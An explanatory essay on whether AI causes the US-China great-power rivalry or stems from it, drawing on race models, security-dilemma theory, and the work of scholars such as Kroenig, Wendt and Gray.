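# Does AI Drive Great-Power Rivalry or Result from It?

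## What it means to ask whether AI or rivalry comes first

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each regards the other as its chief competitor in AI and in many other areas. Officials and scholars of international relations disagree about whether AI makes great powers compete or whether powers that already compete have drawn AI into a contest that would have gone on without it. The answer affects policy, because a government that blames AI for the rivalry will want to control the technology, while one that thinks the rivalry came first will want to repair relations with the other country.

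The two camps rely on much the same evidence. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan (2023), in *On geopolitics and innovation*, put the US Defense Department's expected unclassified spending on AI at $1.1 billion for fiscal 2023, twice the 2016 amount. In 2022 Washington introduced chip controls, which limit sales of advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, to a rival. Talk of a race is also widespread. President Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in 2026.

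Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, read such signs as the beginnings of a contest that AI itself could set off. If the first state to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might dominate the world, that prospect gives each side reason to fear the other. But the same signs also look like results of an older hostility. When Lloyd Austin, then US defense secretary, asked Congress for about $840 billion for fiscal 2024, he justified the budget by citing strategic competition with China, and only a small part of the money was for AI. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan treat great-power competition as both a cause and a consequence of new military technology. That may well be right, but it leaves open how much each drives the other.

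### Terms

A great-power rivalry is a lasting contest between major states that each see the other as a threat to their security or standing. North and South Korea are rivals, but neither is a great power. Scholars differ on the details of the definition. *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, lists five requirements: roughly comparable power, a shared belief in mutual hostility, an expectation of further competition, specific disputes that the two states cannot resolve, and some history of conflict. RAND found all five in US relations with both China and Russia in 2019.

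Echevarria (2026), in *Strategic Rivalries*, prefers a shorter list from the political scientist William Thompson, under which rivals see their relationship as more adversarial than cooperative, compete at a similar level, and pose recurring threats to each other that could turn military. Technology appears in neither list. Echevarria notes that rivals have historically quarrelled mostly over territory and over position, meaning regional or global rank. AI could contribute to disputes over position, since a state that expects AI to settle global rank will see a competitor's progress as a challenge to its own rank.

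An arms race is a narrower idea, an unusually fast military build-up by two or more states, each responding to the other. The usual example is the British and German naval programmes before the First World War. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses a threshold from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year and arms-race growth above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. Military AI fell far short of that on the fiscal 2020 figures Scharre used, but those are too old to settle the matter today. Wallace also counted only growth that comes from the competition itself, not from domestic forces, so calling something an "AI arms race" in his sense already assumes that competition is driving the build-up.

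A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated it with the same two navies. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, Britain thought it could only be meant for attack. The idea matters because, as Glaser (1997) explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, states whose goals are basically compatible can still end up in competition, and even at war. So a new technology could, in principle, create a rivalry between states that had no quarrel before.

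Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Railways, for example, can carry grain or troops. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if Britain and Russia both built railways there, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memorandum still favoured building, because a Russian line with no British one would be much worse. It did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

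AI is unusually dual-use. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) likens it to electricity or the combustion engine more than to any particular weapon. Russia's Lancet attack drones, for instance, find their targets with small Nvidia computers (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*). This makes causes harder to identify, because a government may pay for a data centre out of fear of a rival, hope for economic growth, or both.

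Technological determinism, finally, is the view that technology shapes political events largely independently of human choices and institutions. Karl Marx, for example, expected railways to dissolve the caste system in India. Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" sounds similarly deterministic. TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* quotes Putin but warns against treating technology as the "master variable" of history, because so much depends on how people and organisations adopt and use it. A person can believe that AI drives rivalry by pushing states towards hostility without being a determinist, as long as they think the states' leaders could have resisted.

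### What "AI causes rivalry" can mean

The claim that AI causes great-power rivalry may mean that AI started it, intensifies it, or changes its form. Each version needs different evidence. Showing that AI started a rivalry requires evidence that the two states would not have become rivals without it. The claim that AI intensifies a rivalry is weaker, and it can be true even if the rivalry is decades older than the technology. Rendall and colleagues make both kinds of claim. They warn that the prospect of superintelligence could set off a security dilemma, and that a race would worsen existing tensions between Washington and Beijing over Taiwan.

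A rivalry can also change form without becoming any worse. In *National Power After AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects AI to change both how nations create power and their motives. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, points to the Cold War, when nuclear weapons and space flight took on ideological meaning and national prestige far beyond their military value and so shaped the whole Soviet-American contest. But two hostile states that start counting chips instead of warships may be just as hostile as before. For that reason, "driver" here means a factor without which the rivalry would not have begun or would be clearly weaker, which excludes a factor that changes only the rivalry's form.

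The reverse claim, that rivalry causes AI, needs the same care, because rivalry might explain why AI exists, how fast it advances, or in which direction. The claim that rivalry explains why AI exists is the hardest to defend. Profit drives most innovation in the field, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes, and the leading companies do not build weapons as their main business. The US government's share of the world's research and development spending fell from 36 percent in 1960 to 3.1 percent in 2019, according to Cantafio Apitz and Marijan.

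It is more plausible that rivalry speeds up AI development, because governments can add money and remove obstacles, and more plausible still that it influences the direction of development. In January 2026, according to Notre Dame University's Kroc Institute, US secretary of war Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". China's policy of military-civil fusion gives its government direct influence over what civilian developers work on. Someone who calls AI an outcome of the rivalry, in the sense that it exists or takes its current form because of the rivalry, may mean only military AI.

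These positions could all be true. Commerce may have created modern AI, rivalry may have turned part of it towards war, and the military part may then have made the rivalry worse.

### Four causal patterns

When two things rise together, there are four simple ways to account for it, apart from coincidence.

**AI leads to rivalry.** States come to believe that AI could give one of them a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on the others. Each then fears that another will gain that advantage first, and tolerable relations become hostile.

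**Rivalry leads to AI.** States that already fear each other look for anything that might give them an edge. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. On this account, AI matters because it is the important technology of the moment, and another technology would have played the same role.

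**A third cause may drive both AI and rivalry.** Companies and officials may gain from talk of a race whether or not one exists. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the arms race story is a central argument for limiting regulation in the United States. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in Lawfare, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), and contends that no real US-China race exists and that American firms have used the story to attract resources. To count as a third cause, such talk must both bring money or light rules to AI and harden opinion against the other country. If it does only the first, it explains the AI boom but not the rivalry.

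**AI and rivalry reinforce each other.** *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how countries race to develop AI ahead of their rivals, and how that competition could raise tensions. This is a feedback loop, in which each increases the other, but its existence doesn't show which came first.

An intervening variable carries or amplifies the effect of a deeper cause but does not start the process. RAND's *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* gives an example from the Sino-Soviet split. Chinese leaders' pursuit of higher standing in the communist world led each side to see the other as a threat, and that sense of threat made the relationship unstable. The sense of threat did real damage, but it was an intervening variable because it resulted from China's pursuit of standing.

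AI may play the same role between the United States and China. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has made a similar argument about new weapons in general. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* summarizes her view as being that technology may sometimes be necessary for a conflict to escalate but is not an independent cause. Talmadge was writing about escalation once a war has begun, so her argument applies to the origins of rivalry only by analogy. The categories also overlap somewhat. If the rivalry would be clearly weaker without AI, then AI is a driver in the weaker sense even though it did not start the rivalry.

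### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence can bear on these patterns: sequence (whether AI or rivalry came first), comparison (whether states share the technology without hostility, or are hostile without new technology), response (whether AI or rivalry changes when something pushes the other), and removal (whether one fades when the other does). Under each pattern, one would expect roughly the following.

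| Pattern | Sequence | Comparison | Response | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads to rivalry | AI advances, or the expectation of them, come first | States with advanced AI grow hostile even without older quarrels | A leap in AI raises hostility | Hostility eases if AI stalls |
| Rivalry leads to AI | Hostility comes first | Hostile states race over whatever technology is at hand; friendly ones share AI calmly | A political crisis raises AI spending | The AI push slackens after a reconciliation |
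| Third cause | Lobbying or official campaigns come before both | Both are strongest where the interested parties are strongest | A push to one alone leaves the other unchanged | Both fade when the interested parties lose influence |
| Feedback loop | Either may come first; later steps alternate | Hostility and AI effort are greatest where both are present | Each rises when the other does | Ending one weakens the other but may not end it |

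All of this requires measuring AI effort, and the measures are poor. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for the Pentagon's AI-related research in fiscal 2020. That is several times the unclassified figure that Cantafio Apitz and Marijan give for three years later, so the two counts evidently cover different things. CEPA warns that there are so many statistics on the AI race that careful selection can support any story.

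Checking which came first is the easiest test to apply, but it is also easy to misuse. The answer depends on what counts as the start of AI, since AI research began in the 1950s but ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. Governments also act on expectations and can arm themselves against a machine that nobody has built, so hostility may precede a technology and still result from it. Even if the rivalry were clearly older than AI, that would show only that AI did not start it, since AI might still have greatly intensified it.

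Comparing cases helps separate the effect of AI from other causes of rivalry. Japan and the Netherlands are essential to making advanced chips, yet instead of racing the United States they adopted their own chip controls after Washington did. Conversely, Echevarria draws on a record of 139 rivalries since 1815, most of which ended before modern AI existed. AI is therefore neither sufficient to make two states rivals nor necessary for rivalry in general. But comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI in the most important case, the United States and China. Japan and the Netherlands are American allies and much smaller powers, and no other pair of states is similar enough to serve as a control.

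A response test comes closer to an experiment, but the event that prompts the response seldom isolates a single cause. After the American chip controls, China blocked mergers between its companies and US semiconductor firms, and barred chips from the American maker Micron from critical infrastructure. The controls concerned AI but were also an unfriendly act, and China could have been responding to either, so its reaction fits more than one pattern. Kempkey and colleagues raise the related difficulty of distinguishing reciprocal racing from parallel modernization. Two armed forces may buy similar systems in the same years because the systems have become available, with neither reacting to the other. The researchers also caution against counting a shared driver twice by treating one trend that appears in two places as two separate pieces of evidence.

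The most telling test would be to remove either AI or the US-China rivalry and see whether the other persisted, but nobody can yet run it because neither has gone away. Past rivalries can serve as a substitute. Of Echevarria's 139 rivalries, 76 ended peacefully, without either side losing its capacity to compete. The Sino-Soviet rivalry faded after 1989 although both Beijing and Moscow kept their nuclear weapons, which suggests that the weapons alone were not sustaining it. If a rivalry instead outlasts a suspected cause, that is weaker evidence against the cause, because budgets, ministries and firms may by then depend on the rivalry. Even if hostility between Washington and Beijing survived a collapse in AI investment, AI might still have helped to bring it about.

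## The case that AI drives great-power rivalry

The case for AI as the driver is that a technology that might quickly overturn the present balance of power can make rivals of two governments that could otherwise live with that balance, even if neither wants conquest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states compete because nobody else will protect them, not because they want to dominate.

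### From a power shift to a contest

A state that falls behind in one kind of weapon can usually compensate with another. AI might be different, because it could speed up the invention of everything else. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system working together, each doing first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if they made AI research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

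Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military value of a technological lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his widely read essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). An American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open an equally large gap, because decades of military research would take only a few years. He added that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved itself fast enough.

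Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of decisive advantage. A state might be able to subdue its rivals in most ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked, or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" that gave it complete control over their fate.

Power could also shift more slowly. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which took decades but changed what made a country strong. Railways favoured countries rich in the raw materials for steel. A slow shift gives governments time to adapt, so the case that AI drives rivalry is strongest if the change is fast.

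Once leaders expect a fast shift, being behind looks dangerous even if the other side has done nothing hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this, reporting that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. In the experiment's game, the unsafe choice gave a higher payoff in every round whatever the other player did, although two safe players would finish better off than two unsafe ones once the accumulated risk could exceed about 13 percent. However, the players stood for AI developers, and governments may respond differently to falling behind.

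Fear of being overtaken can also tempt a state to strike before its rival grows stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both episodes show how much a coming shift in power can frighten people, but the countries were already enemies, so neither shows that a technology can create a rivalry where none existed.

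The leading state would find it hard to calm these fears with a promise. Suppose the United States were ahead and pledged never to use superintelligence to coerce China. Even if the pledge were sincere, it would matter most once the United States was strong enough to break it without penalty, when no court or alliance could enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. China would have a reason to act before the United States became that strong, and the United States, expecting that, would have a reason to hurry. The two states could end up competing to change the present order even if both preferred to keep it.

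Arms control runs into the same difficulty. When Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their nuclear forces in the 1980s, each still had thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. Aschenbrenner contrasted this with AI. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, a country might win through a secret programme, and each side would worry that the other had one.

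### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Governments can reduce such worries if they can see what the other side is doing. They can photograph missile silos and count warships, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI, and that tests of what AI systems can do are often imprecise or wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and in a crisis both might expect to win.

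The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than powerful AI itself. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that a faster and more open race could even make things more stable, because it would shorten the time states spend guessing. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all important mental work at least as well as people.) Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. On either view, the development of AI would add to the danger.

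Knowing how much AI a rival has would not reveal what the rival uses it for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that a technology is harder to control by agreement when its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and when it has spread widely through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to see more to tell the uses apart, and the wider the spread, the more military and commercial secrets this exposes. AI has both problems. To find out whether a model was being used to plan deliveries or air strikes, an inspector might need access to what its owner most wanted to hide.

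AI does leave some physical traces. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, notes that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips for training AI is a physical installation, and Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find undeclared data centres. But a satellite image does not show what a data centre's owner will do with the models inside, so a cautious government may still assume the worst.

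The American chip controls of October 2022 show how this can happen. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, explains that since the 1990s Washington had approved sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes while refusing those that would directly and significantly strengthen its armed forces. This policy required American officials to tell civilian buyers from military ones. As China tied its companies more closely to the state and its civilian industry more closely to the military, they lost confidence that they could, and turned to restrictions on the whole country. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the aim was to limit China's military capacity, not to separate the two economies, but one analyst saw an open attempt to stop China becoming an advanced economic peer. Each government could see a threat in what the other called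 ordinary trade or caution.

Kot's account only partly supports the case for AI as a driver, because some of the ambiguity came from how China organises its economy. Washington would presumably have worried less about the same chips in a country where firms could refuse the army. Kot also cautions that the thesis rests on a single case.

### A two-state game

A simple game shows how a technology could make two states compete without making either more hostile. Each state chooses either to restrain its AI programme or to race. The first entry in each cell is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's. W is the prize for racing alone.

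| | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, W |
| **State 1 races** | W, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose W is 2. If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing, so it holds back too. The same is true for State 2, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that expects the other to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Which outcome occurs depends on trust. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

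Now suppose a technical advance raises W to 5. If State 2 restrains, State 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The states race because the technology's prize has grown, without either government becoming more aggressive or less trustworthy.

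A state may have reason to race even before W reaches 3, the point at which racing becomes the better response to a rival that holds back. At W = 2.5, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. As W approaches 3, it needs to be almost certain. A growing prize can therefore end a cautious peace while both governments would still prefer to keep it.

More detailed models give similar results. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives A, the other receives B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. Accelerating against a careful rival pays when

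(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by what winning adds. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, it equals 2. A shared cost of 3 then makes mutual caution stable. But if A rises to 18, the left side becomes 4 and each country accelerates whatever the other does. In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly and AGI can arrive in any round. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. This suggests that rivalry should worsen as AGI gets closer.

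However, more powerful AI may be more dangerous to everyone, including the winner. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. They find that states pause out of self-interest if they think losing control of superintelligence would be harmful enough, and that this threshold is lower when the winner's advantage is smaller. Racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

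*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the risk of disaster above which a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too. The threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if disaster is 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a state whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing.

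Others think states would race anyway. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's victory more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The two positions are compatible because the forum post describes what happens when each state is confident that the other will stop, while fear of losing matters when a state expects its rival to continue. Shared danger makes an agreement possible, but states also need that confidence in each other to reach one.

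### One mechanism, opposite policies

People who accept most of this argument disagree sharply about what to do. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to secure a lead of perhaps two years, partly by protecting their laboratories from spies. Once China knew it could not win, he wanted them to offer it a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to act well before that point. A giant American superintelligence project would be visible from space and open to attack, and China would not wait to find out whether the United States would dominate the world or lose control of its AI. They propose relying on the existing threat that each side could sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This would require inspections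 or other forms of openness, so that neither side attacked a data centre that was only running a consumer chatbot.

Rendall and colleagues worry more that the United States will start a contest that China has not yet clearly joined. They want Washington to avoid doing so and to share research on keeping AI under control, much as it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

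The disagreement is largely about how a state behaves when it expects to lose. Aschenbrenner thought it would negotiate, Hendrycks and colleagues think it would resort to sabotage, and Rendall and colleagues fear that it would start racing in earnest. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing at all, because if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, racing for it raises the risk of a great-power war. In the game above, a state that raced alone might be attacked before it could collect the prize, W, so racing alone would be worth less than W.

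### Do leaders believe in a decisive advantage?

The mechanism depends on what governments expect of AI, and some American officials appear to expect a great deal. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI.

Other American decisions fit poorly with this. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought a few months' lead would decide its survival would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on Philipp Dubach's blog, concludes that Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicted trends in computing and energy better than it predicted politics. Aschenbrenner had expected a security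 response rather than the commercial deals and looser controls that followed.

Defenders of the argument can answer that beliefs may change quickly. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but think these policymakers might risk even nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The beliefs also don't need to be correct. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is close to a disarming first strike may still attack. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument mainly a forecast that hostility will grow as leaders come to take superintelligence seriously, and it explains little of the earlier hostility.

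### Would a lead last?

If a rival can soon copy whatever the leader builds, winning is worth less and W falls. Aschenbrenner's own essay gives reasons to expect copying. He argued that China could steal the key methods from American laboratories, and that someone could explain the most important of them in a one-hour call. He also noted that Google had looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He proposed locking down the laboratories, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep secrets from a superpower, partly because Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. If they are right, a long American lead is unlikely.

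A state that invents a weapon also needs an army that can use it. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Kreps and Mueller, points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. This weakens the comparison with the Gulf War, in which the coalition already had better weapons than Iraq in the field and forces able to use them. Fearon also doubts that reaching AGI first would let a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

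The defenders' best answer is that a lead does not have to last if the leader can use it at once. Aschenbrenner imagined early superintelligence disabling an opponent's forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons in large numbers. A brief lead might even be more dangerous than a lasting one, since the leader has to use it before it disappears. But this argument requires a sudden and very large jump in usable power. If the jump is smaller, fast copying by rivals should make the contest less desperate.

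### Do the payoffs already assume hostility?

In the game, a state gets 0 if it restrains while the other races, which implies that the winner will use its lead against the loser. Between friendly states, the loser might do quite well, with access to new medicines and a richer trading partner. If the loser received 1.5 instead of 0, restraint would be the better choice at W = 2 whatever the other state did. At W = 5, a state would still do better to race if the other restrained, but it would do better to restrain if the other raced, so the two would no longer be locked into racing each other.

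W may also include hostility, because the power to coerce another country is worth most to a government that expects to need it. Roussel and colleagues explicitly include hostility in their winner's advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as winner-takes-all by setting the follower's share of the economic benefit close to zero. Such a model can show that a large prize produces a race, but not that the prize would be as large between states that trusted each other.

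The defenders can reply that the low payoff comes from the commitment problem, not from an earlier quarrel. A government might trust its neighbour's present leaders and still refuse to let that country become all-powerful, because nobody knows who will lead it in twenty years. The present leaders' goodwill is less reassuring when the possible gap in power is larger. Aschenbrenner said he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and argued that the United States should not take the chance.

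This reply is convincing for unallied states that are wary of each other, but less so as a general rule. Japan and the Netherlands could also worry about what a future American government might do with superintelligence, yet both sided with Washington on chip controls. Long experience and shared institutions seem to have kept them expecting a clear benefit from an American lead. AI probably drives rivalry only where some mistrust already exists, though a little may be enough.

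## The case that rivalry drives AI

The opposing case is that governments have aims before they have any particular technology, and they use whatever they can invent or buy to pursue them. On this view, China's AI alarms the United States because the two countries were already at odds, and the same AI in a friendly country would be welcome or at least tolerable. The argument contains two claims. The first is that hostility decides whose technology looks dangerous. The second is that hostility makes governments develop more AI, or different AI, than they otherwise would. The first claim has much better support, though most of it comes from work on nuclear weapons and war.

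### Kroenig's objections to starting with technology

In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021), a political scientist at Georgetown University, raises three objections to the view that AI, hypersonic missiles and similar inventions will undermine nuclear deterrence. Deterrence rests on second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and still retaliate. The analysts he disputes worry that new technology could help one side destroy the other's second-strike forces, and that the threatened side might fire them first in a crisis rather than lose them.

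One objection is that this "use it or lose it" reasoning leaves a frightened government only two options, starting a nuclear war or suffering a disarming attack. A real government has many others, such as dispersing its missiles or offering a concession. Starting a nuclear war would be the riskiest and most damaging choice, and the usual theory of deterrence holds that states are reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed opponent.

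Kroenig also thinks the analysts rely on an outdated theory of peace, in which states are safest when their power is roughly equal. The leading current theory, the bargaining model of war, implies nearly the opposite. When two states are evenly matched, each can plausibly believe that it would win or that the other would give way, so they find it harder to settle a dispute without fighting. Kroenig cites evidence that conflict is more common when power is evenly matched than when it is lopsided. This fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which racing is most likely when two states are nearly level. But Kroenig also counts rapid shifts in power among the causes of war. Even if a commanding lead makes a state safe, building that lead may cause such a shift.

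Kroenig's main objection is that these studies are too abstract. Scholars imagine an unnamed nuclear state facing an identical rival and ask whether a new weapon would tempt it to strike first. The game between State 1 and State 2 has the same form. If a model leaves out the states' actual quarrels, little besides technology is left to explain the result.

Kroenig argues that the effect of new weapons depends on the goals of the states that have them. The United States and its allies built the present international order and want to keep it, so new weapons in their hands should mostly protect what already exists. China and Russia want to change that order, and the same weapons might help them do so by force. As evidence, he notes that the United States had a great military advantage after the Cold War and did not use it to attack nuclear-armed great powers or their allies. The Soviet Union,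 by contrast, started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents, according to the International Crisis Behavior dataset.

Kroenig thinks the main danger is a regional war that escalates. Cyberattacks and swarms of cheap drones directed by AI might convince Beijing that it could take Taiwan before American forces could stop it. The United States might then defend Taiwan, and one side might eventually use a nuclear weapon. AI would have helped cause a nuclear war without threatening anyone's second-strike force, so Kroenig considers the risk broader than the analysts do. He thinks the problem is who holds the technology, so he wants the leading democracies to keep their technological edge, deny military technology to China and Russia, and use arms control mainly to preserve the present distribution of power. If the technology itself were the problem, he reasons, governments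 should keep it from every state.

The Taiwan scenario gives technology a larger role than Kroenig's general argument suggests. China has long wanted to absorb Taiwan, but in the scenario the new weapons lead to war. Kroenig also allows that a state's ambitions can grow with its power. This is close to Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about sudden shifts in power, except that Kroenig expects only certain states to exploit such shifts.

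### Whose status quo?

Kroenig's conclusions depend on dividing states into those that defend the existing order and revisionists that want to change it. Officials in Moscow or Beijing would dispute this division. By Kroenig's own account, the United States used its power after the Cold War to "deepen and expand" its system, and Russia resents the spread of American alliances to its borders. From Moscow's perspective, that expansion changed the existing order. The point about American restraint is also narrow. It covers only nuclear-armed great powers and their allies, which leaves out the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for instance.

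Scholars disagreed in a similar way during the Cold War. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes explanations of war that blame interest groups, dangerous weapons or aggressive states. Kroenig's explanation blames aggressive states. But according to the same article, Cold War scholars described both superpowers as ideological and especially prone to war. Some theorists also expect a dominant state to try to stop a rising one before it catches up. If they are right, defending the status quo could also lead to war.

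Kroenig could reply that a label can be correct even if people dispute it. Russia did invade Georgia and Ukraine, and China has not ruled out force against Taiwan. This is a reasonable answer to who is more likely to start a war, but it is less helpful for explaining a rivalry, which depends on what each state believes about the other as well as on what each wants. Even if Washington had purely defensive aims, an American lead in AI could frighten Beijing into a build-up of its own.

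### The same technology in friendly hands

Politics can come first without either side being the aggressor. *Constructing International Politics* (Wendt, 1995) argues that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. Wendt is a constructivist, a scholar who thinks shared beliefs and habits shape what states want and fear. He concludes that weapons and money affect politics only through what states already understand about each other.

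Wendt explains the security dilemma in the same way, as a relationship in which states distrust each other so much that they assume the worst. States create this dilemma through their own conduct. Arming deepens the distrust, while reassurance can ease it, as Wendt thinks Soviet policy did in the late 1980s. In Jervis's naval example, by contrast, much of the trouble came from what a large fleet could do.

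Wendt's view also suggests an answer to the commitment problem, because he thinks certainty about another state's future conduct is too high a standard. He points out that he can't be certain of walking safely to class, but an attack that is possible may still be very unlikely. But a city has police and courts, while nobody could police a state with a decisive advantage. A government might therefore worry about even a small chance that a friendly state would turn on it.

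Washington seems to treat AI roughly as Wendt would expect. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and France, buy advanced AI chips almost freely while keeping strict limits on China. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but not because it had come to see those allies as threats. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss sabotaging a rival's AI projects, but a threat to sabotage a French laboratory would seem absurd.

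However, Wendt's comparison is harder to make with AI. His example works because the friend has a hundred times as many weapons as the enemy. No American ally is ahead of China in AI, so Washington may be calm about Britain, Japan and France because they are friends or because they are behind. Weak but hostile states offer a better test. The United States also restricts chip sales to Russia, Iran and North Korea, although all three are well behind Britain and France in AI. This suggests that hostility matters apart from capability, even if those countries would face sanctions without AI. Capability clearly matters too, since American officials worry much more about Chinese AI than about North Korean AI.

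Allies can still worry about each other's technology. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips, and in 1987 the Reagan administration put 100 percent tariffs on some Japanese electronics in a dispute over the chip trade. The dispute was bitter, but the two countries remained allies and neither prepared for war with the other. AI could easily cause similar trade disputes between the United States and its allies. If Wendt is right, such disputes should become security rivalries only where trust has already broken down.

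### Gray and weapons as symptoms

The strategist Colin Gray regarded weapons as a symptom of political hostility. His *House of Cards* (1992) uses the history of twentieth-century arms limitation to argue that agreements reflect the state of international relations and do not change it. As Payne explains in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), Gray thought that countries' weapons programmes follow from their political relations and from their "strategic cultures", the habits of thought about war that each has acquired through its history. Gray's *Weapons Don't Make War* argues more generally that policy gives weapons their meaning and not the other way round.

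*Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) traced the Soviet-American military rivalry to geopolitical and ideological antagonism. Gray suspected that "arms race" was mostly a metaphor that encouraged people to imagine weapons programmes driving each other with little influence from politics. He also warned against concluding that arms races cause wars just because some wars follow them. States that expect to fight will arm themselves, and some will later fight, so the political quarrel could be the cause of both the build-up and the war.

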